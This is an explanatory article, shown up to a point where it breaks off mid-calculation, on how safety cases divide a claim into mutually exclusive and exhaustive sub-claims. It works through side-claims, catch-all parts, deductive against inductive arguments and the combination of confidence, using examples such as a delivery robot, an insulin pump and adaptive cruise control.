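# Mutually Exclusive and Exhaustive Sub-claims in Safety Cases

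## What is a safety case, and what would it mean for its sub-claims to have no gaps and no overlaps?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system may be an aircraft, a railway, an insulin pump or the computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1998) ask for a convincing and valid argument that the system is adequately safe "for a given application in a given environment". The use and setting matter because a pump that is safe on a hospital ward, where nurses check it, may be unsafe in a patient's bedroom, so the argument for the ward does not apply to the bedroom.

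Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Safety cases are now common in rail, cars, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence. Developers of advanced AI have taken them up more recently. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term for a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a growing field of AI safety cases, many of them about catastrophic risks.

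The organisation that builds a system usually writes its safety case, often with several teams or subcontractors each contributing a part. The readership is mixed. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, count developers, assessors, customers, regulators, operators, victims and the designers of neighbouring systems among the people with a stake in it, and point out that they want different things: a customer trades safety off against cost and function, while a regulator cares mainly about safety. These readers have decisions to make. According to SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, the case should inform the choice to deploy a system, to change it, to collect more evidence about it or to retire it. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument for any property, such as security; a safety case is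 the version about safety.)

The work can be heavy. Assessing the software in the computerised protection system of Canada's Darlington reactor took around 50 person-years, which Bishop and Bloomfield think was probably more than the effort of developing it. The resulting delay to the reactor's start-up cost many millions of dollars in income.

### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

No single test can establish that a system is acceptably safe. A safety case therefore divides that broad claim into several narrower sub-claims, and divides those in turn, until each remaining claim is narrow enough for a test report, an analysis or an inspection record to support it directly. The claim above a set of sub-claims is their parent. The standard name for this step is decomposition, which *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes as breaking a broad claim about safety into smaller claims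 about its constituent parts.

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) uses a factory press as its worked example. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. One line of support covers the hazards, which are states or events that can lead to harm. The example has three: the plunger may trap the operator's hands, the drive machinery may trap the operator's hands, and the drive machinery may trap the operator's upper body. Each hazard has a sub-claim that the design sufficiently mitigates it. Two further sub-claims support the one about hands in the drive machinery: that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and that the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report on the design supports the first of these, and that branch ends there. A second line of support has one sub-claim for each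 safety standard or regulation the press must comply with.

Engineers usually draw such arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) takes its name from its three main elements. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Hawkins describes as the more common, came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. Their vocabularies correspond closely:

| Role in the argument | CAE | GSN |
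|---|---|---|
| A statement about the system that may be true or false | Claim | Goal |
| The reasoning that links a claim to the smaller claims below it | Argument | Strategy |
| A test result, analysis or record at the bottom | Evidence | Solution |
| A condition on which the reasoning depends | Side-claim | Assumption |

The GSN assumption and the CAE side-claim in the last row differ in that an assumption stands without support, while a side-claim can have its own argument. The diagram key in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a CAE decomposition needs a side-claim unless the sub-claims logically imply their parent.

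Most people call the resulting diagram a tree, with the top claim as its root and the evidence as its leaves. The GSN standard actually permits a directed acyclic graph, in which one item may support several parents but no claim may support itself, directly or through a loop. For example, one fault-tree analysis can appear beneath two different sub-claims. The diagram only records an argument, which may still be a bad one, and SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish the truth of anything written in it.

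### What "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive" means

The list of hazards for the press may have a gap, because the sub-claims cover only the hazards that somebody identified, and a press can also throw out fragments of metal or damage the operator's hearing. The list also has an overlap, because a single accident in the drive machinery could trap a person's hands and upper body together.

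A division with no overlaps and no gaps is mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, or MECE. The definition comes from elementary set theory. Let X be the whole set and A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ the parts it is divided into.

- The parts are mutually exclusive if no two share a member: Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j. Mathematicians call such parts pairwise disjoint.
- The parts are collectively exhaustive if together they make up the whole: A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ = X.

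When both conditions hold, every member of X falls in exactly one part, and the division is a partition. Textbooks usually add that no part may be empty. Either condition can hold without the other. For the roll of a die, "one" and "six" are exclusive but leave out four results, while "even" and "not six" cover every result but share two and four. "Even" and "odd" form a partition. Sorting people by nationality fails both conditions, since some people have two nationalities and some have none.

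Barbara Minto, who was at the consulting firm McKinsey from 1963 to 1973, coined the abbreviation and applied it to grouping ideas in reports. In an interview for McKinsey's *Barbara Minto*, she credited the idea itself to Aristotle.

### Statements and the cases they cover

Minto's rule was for groups of ideas, and applying it to claims in an argument needs some care. Taken literally, "mutually exclusive sub-claims" describes an argument that cannot work.

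Two statements are mutually exclusive when they cannot both be true. "The robot never travels faster than six kilometres an hour" and "the robot sometimes travels faster than six kilometres an hour" are such a pair. The sub-claims in a safety case have to be true together. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, which sets out part of their method for building safety cases, treat the sub-claims S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ under a parent as premises with an "and" between them:

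S₁ ∧ S₂ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ

A reviewer may accept the parent claim only after accepting every sub-claim. If any two sub-claims exclude each other, they cannot both be true, so the sub-claims cannot jointly support the parent claim, whatever evidence the author collects.

Exhaustiveness goes wrong in a different way. A set of statements is collectively exhaustive when at least one of them must be true, and for a safety case that is far too little. A robot that never catches fire but regularly runs people over makes one of its two sub-claims true. (There is a limited place for "or". Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, allow decompositions in which one true sub-claim is enough, and find them useful in the subsidiary arguments that refute a doubt about the case.)

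What can sensibly be exclusive and exhaustive is the set of things that the sub-claims are about. A parent claim in a safety case is usually a general statement covering many cases: every hazard, every component, every operating condition, every scenario the system might meet. Write X for that set of cases. The parent and its sub-claims then have the following form:

- Parent: for every case x in X, the system handles x safely.
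- Sub-claim i: for every case x in Aᵢ, the system handles x safely.

Here the parts A₁, …, Aₙ can form a partition of X while all the sub-claims are true at once. Suppose one sub-claim covers every trip a robot starts in daylight and another covers every trip it starts after dark. Given an agreed definition of dark, every trip belongs to exactly one group. The two sub-claims are compatible, and the parent claim depends on both. Bloomfield and Rushby call this arrangement a "partitioned" decomposition, over hazards, components or operating conditions, in which each sub-claim is local to its own part. "MECE sub-claims" is best read as shorthand for sub-claims about MECE cases.

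So nobody can judge whether a division is exclusive without knowing what it divides. Hawkins gives the example of an insulin infusion pump with three hazards in its log: blood sugar below the safe minimum, blood sugar above the safe maximum, and infection. These are separate entries in the log, but they can still occur together. At any one instant, a patient can't have blood sugar that is both too low and too high, but can have an infection along with either. Over a whole night of treatment, a patient could suffer all three. Items with different names always look exclusive on a list, so the author needs to say whether the unit is an instant, a treatment or a patient before readers can tell whether they are.

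### A delivery robot with two hazards

Consider a small wheeled robot that carries meals along city pavements. Its developer has listed two hazards, collision and battery fire, and proposes this argument:

- Parent: the robot is acceptably safe for delivering meals in this district.
- Sub-claim 1: the risk from collision is acceptably low.
- Sub-claim 2: the risk from battery fire is acceptably low.

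Both hazards have occurred. Digital Trends' *Delivery robot goes up in flames while out and about in California* reports that a robot delivering meals at the University of California, Berkeley, caught fire in December 2018. A faulty battery was the suspected cause, and the robot's maker, Kiwi, withdrew the fleet while it investigated. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* reports that another company, Serve Robotics, changed its software after crashes so that its robots slow down around bus shelters.

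As statements, the two sub-claims pass the test above, since both can be true and both must be. But as sets of cases, "collision" and "fire" fail both halves of the definition. Let X be all the trips the robot will make in service, C the trips on which it has a collision, and F the trips on which its battery catches fire. C and F overlap, because a car may strike the robot and crush its battery, which then ignites, or a fire may disable the brakes and let the robot roll into somebody. Together they don't make up X, because on most trips neither happens.

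A partition of the trips takes four cells:

| | Battery fire | No battery fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Collision** | Both | Collision alone |
| **No collision** | Fire alone | Neither |

Every trip now belongs in exactly one cell. The "both" cell also reveals a possible gap in the developer's evidence. The evidence on collisions might come from track tests with an intact battery, and the evidence on fires from bench tests with a stationary robot. Neither set of tests covers a burning robot with a pedestrian pinned beneath it, and under the original two headings each team could have assumed that the other was handling that case.

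Bloomfield and Rushby divide the same problem, with two unnamed hazards, into three parts: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and the two together. The robot example has a fourth part, the uneventful trip, which they leave out because they divide only the scenarios in which the parent claim would be false. They also note that a second instance of a hazard may arise while the system is still dealing with the first, as when a robot that has just hit a bollard is knocked by a cyclist. Their remedy is to let the third part stand for "everything else" and to justify that choice explicitly.

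The "neither" cell needs closer scrutiny than its name suggests, because it holds not only the uneventful trips but also every trip that goes wrong in a way the developer never listed. In January 2026 a food-delivery robot in Miami had a hardware failure, stopped on a railway line and was destroyed by a train, injuring no one, according to the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026). If "collision" means that the robot drives into something, this trip belongs under "neither". If it means any impact involving the robot, the trip belongs under "collision alone", but tests of how well the robot avoids pedestrians would be irrelevant to it. A robot that breaks down across a dropped kerb and forces a wheelchair user into the road falls under "neither" on both definitions.

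The four cells are exhaustive as a matter of logic, because a trip either includes a collision or does not, and likewise for a fire. This kind of completeness requires no knowledge of robots, and it doesn't show that anyone has considered what can happen on the trips in each cell. A sub-claim about the "neither" cell needs as much support as the others, and probably more, because the developer has no named hazard to test for.

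Dividing trips by every combination of hazards also becomes unwieldy, because n hazards have 2ⁿ combinations. Three hazards have eight, and ten have 1,024. An alternative is to sort trips by which listed hazard occurs first, with a rule for ties. This gives only n + 1 parts, including one for trips with no listed hazard, but each sub-claim must then cover whatever follows from the first hazard, such as a fire after a crash.

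### Why practitioners want both properties

The most obvious reason to make sub-claims exhaustive is that an argument covering only most of the hazards does not show that the whole system is safe. Hawkins cites the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and concluded that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss. SCSC's guidance for reviewers lists the same fault under coverage and gives the example of a conclusion about all hazards that rests on evidence about only some of them.

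Exclusiveness matters mainly because it helps prevent double counting. If the robot's developer credits one successful crash-and-fire test to both the collision and fire headings and then adds the two up, the total overstates what the test achieved. How far this distorts confidence depends on how the assessor combines the sub-claims. Even when sub-claims cover separate cases, their evidence can share a flaw. SCSC points out that two strands of evidence may both start from the same flawed model of the system, and this can happen even when the strands concern different trips.

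Dividing a claim without gaps or overlaps also lets different teams work on the sub-claims separately. Bishop and Bloomfield recommend a short top-level argument supported by a subsidiary safety case for each subsystem, and suggest that the customer can contractually require the subcontractor to deliver a subsystem's case. For the robot, the battery supplier could cover fires and the navigation team could cover collisions. This only works if someone is also responsible for trips with both a fire and a collision, because situations that a contract leaves unassigned tend to stay unassigned.

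Reviewers also benefit. When Wilson and colleagues studied industrial safety cases, they invariably had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract the argument, and they expected an explicit structure to give assessors a better chance of detecting a flaw. With a partition, the reviewer can check that a parent claim's sub-claims cover it without overlapping, then examine each sub-claim separately. Bloomfield and Rushby include that check in the diagram as a side-claim that the parts are "disjoint and complete", and this side-claim needs its own supporting argument.

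## When do the sub-claims together prove the claim above them?

A set of sub-claims proves its parent when nobody could accept all of them and consistently reject the parent. Few lists of sub-claims meet that standard on their own. For the delivery robot, "the risk from collision is acceptably low" and "the risk from battery fire is acceptably low" can both be true even if the robot keeps forcing wheelchair users into the road. The argument needs another premise, the side-claim, to rule that out.

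### The decomposition block

In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) analysed the structure of real cases and derived a small set of standard argument steps called blocks. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, originally allowed only five kinds of step and now includes a sixth for refuting doubts. The decomposition block replaces a parent claim with several sub-claims by working through an explicit list, such as the components of a system, its hazards, or the past, present and future. The other original blocks make a vague claim precise, carry a claim from one model of the system to another, derive a claim by calculation, or attach evidence.

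A decomposition block has the parent claim at the top, the sub-claims below, a written justification between them, and the side-claim to one side. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give its logic as follows, where ⊃ means "implies" and ∧ means "and":

side-claim ⊃ (sub-claim 1 ∧ … ∧ sub-claim n ⊃ parent claim)

In words, if the side-claim is true, then the sub-claims together imply the parent. This is equivalent to a simpler formula:

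(side-claim ∧ sub-claim 1 ∧ … ∧ sub-claim n) ⊃ parent claim

A step of this form is deductive, meaning that if everything on the left is true, the parent must be true. An inductive step only makes the parent more credible. A deductive step can still lead to a false conclusion if one of its premises is false.

The simpler formula shows that the side-claim is logically just another premise. The diagram keeps it separate so that reviewers can examine it on its own, which is useful because, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe, conditions of this sort are often the main source of remaining doubt. Other authors put these conditions among the ordinary sub-claims. *PLACIDUS* (2024), which uses GSN, calls a case deductive if the sub-claims at every step are enough to establish their parent. Its example concerns model checking, in which software searches a model of a system for behaviour that violates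 a stated property. Four sub-claims support the conclusion that the real system has the property: the model represents the system, the formal specification captures the intended property, the search found no violations, and the search procedure is sound. The third sub-claim gives the result of the search, and the other three must hold for that result to support the conclusion. An Assurance 2.0 author could move those three into a side-claim without changing the logic.

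A parent claim that a system handles every case in a set X safely can be divided into sub-claims, one for each of the parts A₁ to Aₙ. If the parts together make up X, every case in X belongs to at least one part, and the sub-claim for that part establishes that the system handles the case safely. The sub-claims together therefore prove the parent claim. If the parts leave out some cases in X, the proof fails because no sub-claim covers those cases. The parts don't need to be mutually exclusive, since an overlap only means that two sub-claims cover the same case.

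### What the side-claim must secure

The proof is short because its parent claim is about individual cases, and each sub-claim is the same claim restricted to some of those cases. Most safety claims don't have this simple form, so a side-claim usually has to establish that the list is complete, that the argument has dealt with combinations of the listed items, and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole.

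Hawkins's insulin pump example illustrates an incomplete list. Hawkins supposes that experience with earlier pumps has revealed a fourth hazard, allergic reactions to the materials, which is missing from the log. All three original sub-claims could be true of a pump that regularly puts patients in hospital with allergic reactions. The remedy is to add the hazard to the log and a fourth sub-claim to the argument.

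Even when the hazard log is complete, two hazards can cause harm in combination. Infection commonly raises blood sugar in people with diabetes, so a pump that controls blood sugar well in an otherwise healthy patient may fail to do so in one whose needle site has become infected. For a decomposition over hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want the side-claim to establish that the argument covers the hazards both individually and in combination. How much extra work this takes depends on the wording of the sub-claims. Sub-claims that cover every situation in which a patient might use the pump already include the combinations, but the combinations are missing if each sub-claim covers one named hazard and its evidence comes from tests in which everything else was normal.

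The requirement that a property carry over from the parts to the whole is easier to overlook. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe it in *Assurance 2.0* as showing that the claim "distributes over its elements". "Contains no lead" distributes over components. If no part of a robot contains lead, counting the solder as a part, then neither does the robot. "Weighs less than five kilograms" does not distribute, and "is safe" generally doesn't either. For example, a battery and a charger may each be safe, but the pair will be dangerous if the charger supplies more voltage than the battery can take.

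When a property does not distribute, the author has to find different sub-claims that together prove the parent claim. Suppose the robot must start braking within 300 milliseconds of a child stepping in front of it. The delays in the camera, the computer and the brakes accumulate, so showing that each responds within 300 milliseconds would not prove the claim. Sub-claims of 100, 150 and 40 milliseconds would prove it, given a side-claim that the stages run one after another with no other delay between them.

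Limits on the frequency of accidents behave in the same way. Suppose a robot has exactly ten hazards, each leading to a serious accident at most once in a million hours of operation. The parent claim is that serious accidents of any kind occur at most once in a million hours. The list is complete and every sub-claim is true, yet the parent claim does not follow. Write Hᵢ for an accident from hazard i during a given hour:

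P(H₁ or H₂ or … or H₁₀) ≤ P(H₁) + P(H₂) + … + P(H₁₀) ≤ 10 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁵

The evidence supports a limit of only ten in a million, which is ten times the limit claimed. For a fleet of 100 robots, each working ten hours a day, the claim allows an average of one serious accident every 1,000 days, while the evidence allows one every 100 days. Making the hazards mutually exclusive doesn't help. If no two accidents can happen in the same hour, the probability of having any accident is exactly the sum of the ten probabilities, which is the worst case the inequality allows. Sub-claims based on a MECE list of hazards can therefore all be true without proving the parent claim.

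The usual repair is to divide the allowance among the hazards before setting the sub-claims. Each of the ten hazards could have a limit of one in ten million per hour, or nine could have 0.5 in ten million and the most troublesome one 5.5 in ten million. Either way, the limits add up to one in a million. But this repair makes the argument more sensitive to gaps, because the whole allowance is now allocated. If an eleventh hazard is found, the developer must tighten one of the other limits to make room for it.

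### Marking a suspected gap

While a safety case is still being written, its author may suspect that a list of sub-claims is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways to mark this suspicion in the diagram and advise choosing one of them.

The simplest option is to label the step inductive, for instance with a small triangle. The label only warns the reader that the sub-claims may not be enough to prove the claim. Clarissa/ASCE, the software tool that accompanied the method, let authors add the triangle but attached no meaning to it.

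A more demanding option is to attach a defeater, which is a recorded doubt or counterclaim about a particular point in the argument. For the robot, it might read "this list omits harm caused by a stationary robot". Because a defeater is itself a claim, somebody can investigate whether it is true. The case is unfinished until somebody refutes the defeater or the author adds the missing sub-claim and finds support for it. If the defeater is refuted, the author keeps the refutation in the case so that later reviewers with the same worry need not start again.

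The author can also add an extra sub-claim marked "possibly missing", with nothing beneath it. No branch of a finished case can be left open, so the empty sub-claim shows that work remains. Later the author either deletes it or replaces it with the missing sub-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby had earlier suggested putting a similar placeholder, "something missing here", in the side-claim, which makes the step deductive in form while keeping the unsupported part visible.

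Placeholders also carry a risk, because Assurance 2.0 lets an author label an unsupported claim as an assumption, and an assumption counts as a proper end to a branch. Someone in a hurry could turn "there may be a hazard missing" into "we assume that no hazard is missing" by changing one label, and the diagram would look finished. A defeater is harder to lose this way, because the author must either refute it or openly accept the doubt.

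### The catch-all part

An author can also make any list complete by adding a final part for everything the other parts leave out, like the "neither" cell in the table of the robot's trips. The side-claim that the list is complete is then true by logic and needs no evidence.

The difficulty moves to the sub-claim about the catch-all part. Compare the two versions:

| | Side-claim | Last sub-claim |
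|---|---|---|
| **Without a catch-all** | Collision and battery fire, alone or together, are the only serious hazards | The risk from battery fire is acceptably low |
| **With a catch-all** | Every trip involves a listed hazard or does not | The risk from anything other than collision or battery fire is acceptably low |

In the first version, the developer must show that no other serious hazards exist, while in the second it must show that any others add little risk. The second is somewhat easier to defend because it tolerates a few rare or minor hazards that nobody has thought of, but both versions require evidence about unidentified hazards.

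Operating experience is one source of such evidence, because an hour without harm is evidence about every hazard, named or not, but it accumulates slowly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the rule of thumb that, with no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has about an even chance of running for another n. On that basis, they estimate that testing alone would take about 115,000 years to support the failure rate expected of critical aircraft systems, which is one in a billion hours. The robot's developer might allow unnamed hazards a total of one accident in ten million hours. Its fleet of 100 would need 27 years to accumulate that many hours, and the software would change many times in that period. Somebody would also have to notice the harm, and a robot's own log will not record that a pedestrian tripped over it after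 it had parked.

Assessors need less evidence from failure-free operation when they already have good reasons for confidence. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if assessors are already 95% confident that a system contains no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. For the catch-all part, however, that prior confidence would have to come from reasons to think that the developer had already found the important hazards, which is the side-claim the catch-all was supposed to replace.

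A safety case can also rely on protections that limit harm whatever its cause. A light robot that never exceeds walking pace can't hit anyone very hard, whether the cause is a faulty camera, a wrong map or a child with a stick. These protections don't cover every situation. Stopping is a sensible response to most surprises on a pavement, but not on the railway line where the Miami robot broke down.

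Narrowing the parent claim can also shrink the catch-all part. Hawkins claims only that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", which leaves every non-routine use outside the argument. This helps only if people use the pump routinely, so Hawkins adds an operational argument that the guidelines define correct use, that users have been trained, and that independent audits check how they use the pump. Some of the evidence, such as training records and audit reports, will not exist until the pump is in use.

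### What supports the side-claim?

The completeness of a list is a claim about the world and needs support like any other. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this side-claim to have its own argument beneath it, become the top claim of a separate case, or stand as an explicit assumption.

We can also ask whether the argument for a side-claim proves it. Hawkins supports the completeness of the pump's hazard log by arguing that the process for finding hazards was rigorous and clearly defined, that qualified people followed it, and that others reviewed the result thoroughly. All of this could be true even if the team missed a hazard such as allergic reactions. Making the step deductive would require another side-claim, such as "a process with these features finds every hazard that matters". That claim would also need support, and the sequence has no obvious end.

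In Assurance 2.0 the sequence ends where the argument meets evidence. The steps between claims are matters of logic, but the step from a test report or an inspection record to a claim is a judgement about weight. Assessors accept the claim once the evidence for it passes some threshold, and from then on the argument treats it as a premise. No further side-claim has to turn the evidence into proof. Even here, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for evidence that discriminates between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, which goes back to codebreaking work in the Second World War, compares how likely the evidence would be in each case:

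log [ P(evidence given the claim) / P(evidence given its negation) ]

If the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence has no weight. Evidence for completeness can have little weight by this measure, because the signed record of a well-run hazard analysis would look almost the same whether the team had found every hazard or missed one. A separate analysis by a second team that found nothing new would be better evidence, because it would have had a real chance of exposing an omission.

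People decide where to set the threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby would stop when the case is indefeasible, a term from the theory of knowledge. It means that the people responsible have considered every credible doubt and are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. Some doubts can remain, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a system designed to survive any two faults, with good evidence that no mission will bring more. A third fault is still possible, so the assessors estimate its likelihood and severity, then either accept the risk on the record or send the design back.

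Stating an assumption is the quickest way to end the sequence, but it provides the least support. An author can write "all hazards have been identified" in an assumption box, and the argument above it will be logically valid. The reader learns that the argument depends on this assumption but gets no reason to believe it.

### Should every step be deductive?

Bloomfield and Rushby think that authors should make every step between claims deductive if they can. Their main reason is that an inductive step "harbors an anonymous doubt". If the sub-claims don't guarantee the parent claim, there must be a reason, and the author should find it and write it down. In 2020 they were fairly flexible, asking for arguments "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary" and accepting inductive steps early in a project. By 2024 they held that a step that isn't deductive is either fallacious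 or missing a sub-claim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

Hawkins describes safety arguments as "mostly inductive in nature", because nobody can prove claims about the safety of a real system with absolute certainty. This view draws on a model of everyday reasoning that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out in the 1950s. In the model, data support a claim, and a warrant explains why the data bear on it. Backing supports the warrant, a rebuttal describes the exceptions, and a qualifier such as "probably" indicates how strong the conclusion is. For the pump, the data might be clinical trial results, used to support the claim that the pump keeps blood sugar in the safe range. The warrant would be that the trial patients resemble the people who will use the pump, and the backing would be a comparison of the two groups' ages and medical histories. A rebuttal might be "unless the tube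 is blocked".

Some of this disagreement is about where to put the uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach Natural Language Deductivism. Its premises need only be reasonable or plausible, and the conclusion is uncertain if they are, so Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim that a safety case delivers certainty. Hawkins would write "these sub-claims make the parent probable", whereas they would write "these sub-claims and this side-claim guarantee the parent, and the side-claim is probably true". The total doubt may be the same in both versions.

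One objection is that an author can make any step deductive by adding the premise "if the sub-claims are true, so is the parent". For example, from "the robot is yellow" and "all yellow robots are acceptably safe", it follows that the robot is acceptably safe. Bloomfield and Rushby can reply that the added premise is explicit, so anyone can see that it is absurd. With the bare inductive step, a reviewer would have to work out what the author had in mind before being able to disagree with it. This is a good reply, but although it shows that deductive form helps reviewers criticise a case, it gives no reason to trust a case merely because it has that form.

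Hawkins exposes hidden premises differently. After each level of decomposition, the developer must look for challenges to it before going further. This step raised the challenge that the pump's hazard log might be incomplete and revealed the missing allergic reactions. In practice, this is close to attaching a defeater to a side-claim, and it worked without anyone having to call the argument deductive.

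The two methods present completeness differently. Hawkins keeps the risk argument, which covers the hazards and their controls, separate from confidence arguments about matters such as the quality of the hazard log, and joins them with labelled links. Hawkins argues that mixing them produces long, rambling cases in which readers lose sight of the risks. Assurance 2.0 puts the completeness of the hazard list in the main argument as a side-claim, although it leaves the details of the hazard analysis outside. Hawkins's layout is probably easier to read, but the side-claim makes gaps easier to find, because someone who reads only the main argument still sees the claim that the list is complete and can question it.

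### The McMaster critique

In *Assurance via model transformations and their hierarchical refinement* (2018), Diskin, Maibaum and colleagues at McMaster University accept that engineers must break large problems into smaller ones, but they doubt that a tree of claims is the right thing to break up. They argue that users of GSN and CAE tend to mix up dividing a system or its goals into parts with drawing logical conclusions about it. They also object that the diagrams leave out the flow of data between the parts, which they consider unacceptable in a safety argument.

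Their example is a simplified adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a chosen speed while keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The safety requirement is that this distance should always exceed the car's braking distance by some margin. Each part has its own requirement:

- The distance sensor never overestimates the distance to the vehicle ahead.
- The speed sensor never underestimates the car's speed.
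- The braking calculator overestimates the braking distance, provided that its data on the road and tyres are accurate.
- The control unit lets the car hold its chosen speed only if the measured distance is at least the estimated braking distance plus the margin. Otherwise it slows the car.

While the car is holding its speed, these requirements give a chain of inequalities:

actual distance > measured distance ≥ estimated braking distance + margin > actual braking distance + margin

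The errors are all on the side of caution, so the requirements for the parts imply the requirement for the whole, even though they are very different from it. However, the chain covers only the time when the control unit detects enough room ahead. If another car cuts in, the control unit will brake, but the chain doesn't guarantee that it will brake in time. A reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would want a side-claim about this case.

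The example also shows why the flow of data matters. Suppose an engineer swaps two wires, so that the distance reading goes to the calculator's speed input. Every sensor still meets its requirement, and so does the calculator, which correctly works out the braking distance for the wrong speed, but the car is now dangerous. A block diagram includes the connections because it shows each component with its inputs and outputs, whereas someone writing a tree of claims has to remember to add a premise about them.

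Diskin and colleagues therefore propose treating assurance as a computation. A function turns raw data about the system into the data an assessor needs, and a final check compares the result with the safety constraints. The safety case author then repeatedly divides the function into smaller ones until each is simple enough to verify. At every division, the replacement must accept any input that the original accepted, preserve every guarantee about the original's output, and produce the same result apart from added detail.

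This criticism is fair for many diagrams but applies less to the logic beneath them. When Diskin and colleagues write out one of their own steps, it has the familiar form: if each subsystem meets its requirement, then the system meets its requirement. They include the connections between subsystems in the definition of the system, where Bloomfield and Rushby could put them in a side-claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer to do complicated analyses outside the argument and bring in only the results, so a McMaster-style model could serve as evidence within an Assurance 2.0 case. The McMaster method makes it harder to forget the connections, but it requires a precise model of the system, which is easier to write for two sensors and a control unit than for a robot among pedestrians.

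It also doesn't settle whether the list at the top is complete. In another example from Diskin and colleagues, a financial adviser must show a regulator that its clients could live on their savings for a chosen period without a salary. The adviser first requires that a client's assets exceed expenses by a set margin. It might add that 75% of the assets must be in low-risk funds, and then that 90% must be insured. Diskin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can formally prove that these three requirements are enough, and they too rely on a documented procedure and expert judgement for that question.

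## Does it matter if sub-claims overlap?

Overlap never makes a safety argument invalid, since two sub-claims that cover the same case just establish it twice. It matters when someone assesses confidence in the parent claim, meaning the subjective probability that the claim is true. Two sub-claims that rest on the same test can look like two reasons for confidence when there is only one. Some overlap is still worth the extra effort, because a second method of checking the same thing may catch what the first missed.

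### Overlap on purpose

In December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby published a method for working out confidence in a parent claim from confidence in its sub-claims. Assessors apply it only after judging the argument logically sound and dealing with its defeaters. The method counts concerns, which are scenarios in which the parent claim would be false. Assessors use their judgement to give each scenario a probability, and the sub-claims eliminate some of the scenarios.

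Picture all the concerns as a rectangle with an area of 1, and the concerns that each sub-claim eliminates as a patch on it. Confidence in the parent is the area that the patches cover between them. For two patches A and B:

conf(parent) = conf(A) + conf(B) − conf(A and B)

The last term is the area under both patches, which would otherwise count twice. The assessors should choose a rule based on what they believe about this term.

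Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that the programmers disabled but left in place. A fault could reactivate such code, with unpredictable results. Testing supports the claim, and so does static analysis, in which software examines the program without running it. Each method addresses the whole claim, so the two overlap by design. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a diversity argument.

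If the two methods fail independently, static analysis eliminates the same proportion of the concerns under the testing patch as it does elsewhere. The overlap is then conf(A) × conf(B), which gives:

conf(parent) = conf(A) + conf(B) − conf(A) × conf(B) = 1 − doubt(A) × doubt(B)

Assessors multiply the doubts about the sub-claims to get the doubt about the parent claim. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so confidence in the parent claim is 99.5%. Reviewers must accept both sub-claims before anyone does this calculation. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the idea that a reader who is unconvinced by one can rely on the other.

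Their method then multiplies the result, 99.5%, by confidence in the side-claim, which states that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. At 90% confidence in the side-claim, overall confidence is about 89.6%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone, even though there is more evidence. Multiplying is too severe here because the tests would still count as evidence even if the two methods shared a weakness. If a false side-claim means falling back on the tests, the calculation should be 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or about 99.1%. Multiplying makes more sense when a false side-claim would leave the parent claim without support.

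### One piece of evidence under two headings

Multiplying doubts gives far too much confidence when the strands are not independent. Suppose the robot's developer cites the same crash-and-fire test under two sub-claims, and the test justifies 90% confidence. Multiplying the doubts would give 10% × 10% = 1%, or 99% confidence, even though the only test leaves 10% doubt.

The correct rule in this case is to take the larger of the two confidences. If every concern that B eliminates is also one that A eliminates, the area under both patches is just conf(B), so:

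conf(parent) = conf(A) + conf(B) − conf(B) = conf(A)

Bloomfield and Rushby call this containment. They see little use for it as a way of arguing, but it gives a safe minimum for confidence in the parent claim when nobody can show that two sub-claims are independent, because adding a sub-claim can never lower that confidence. Confidence can vary widely with the amount of overlap. For two sub-claims at 49% each, confidence in the parent is 49% if they overlap completely, 74% if they are independent and 98% if they don't overlap at all.

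Most real evidence falls between independence and complete duplication. Suppose track tests and computer simulations each give 90% confidence that the robot avoids pedestrians, but the engineers planned both from the same survey of the district. There is a 5% chance that the survey is so wrong that neither result counts. To bring each strand's total doubt to 10%, the doubt that remains when the survey is right must be about 5.3%. If the strands are otherwise independent, the combined doubt is:

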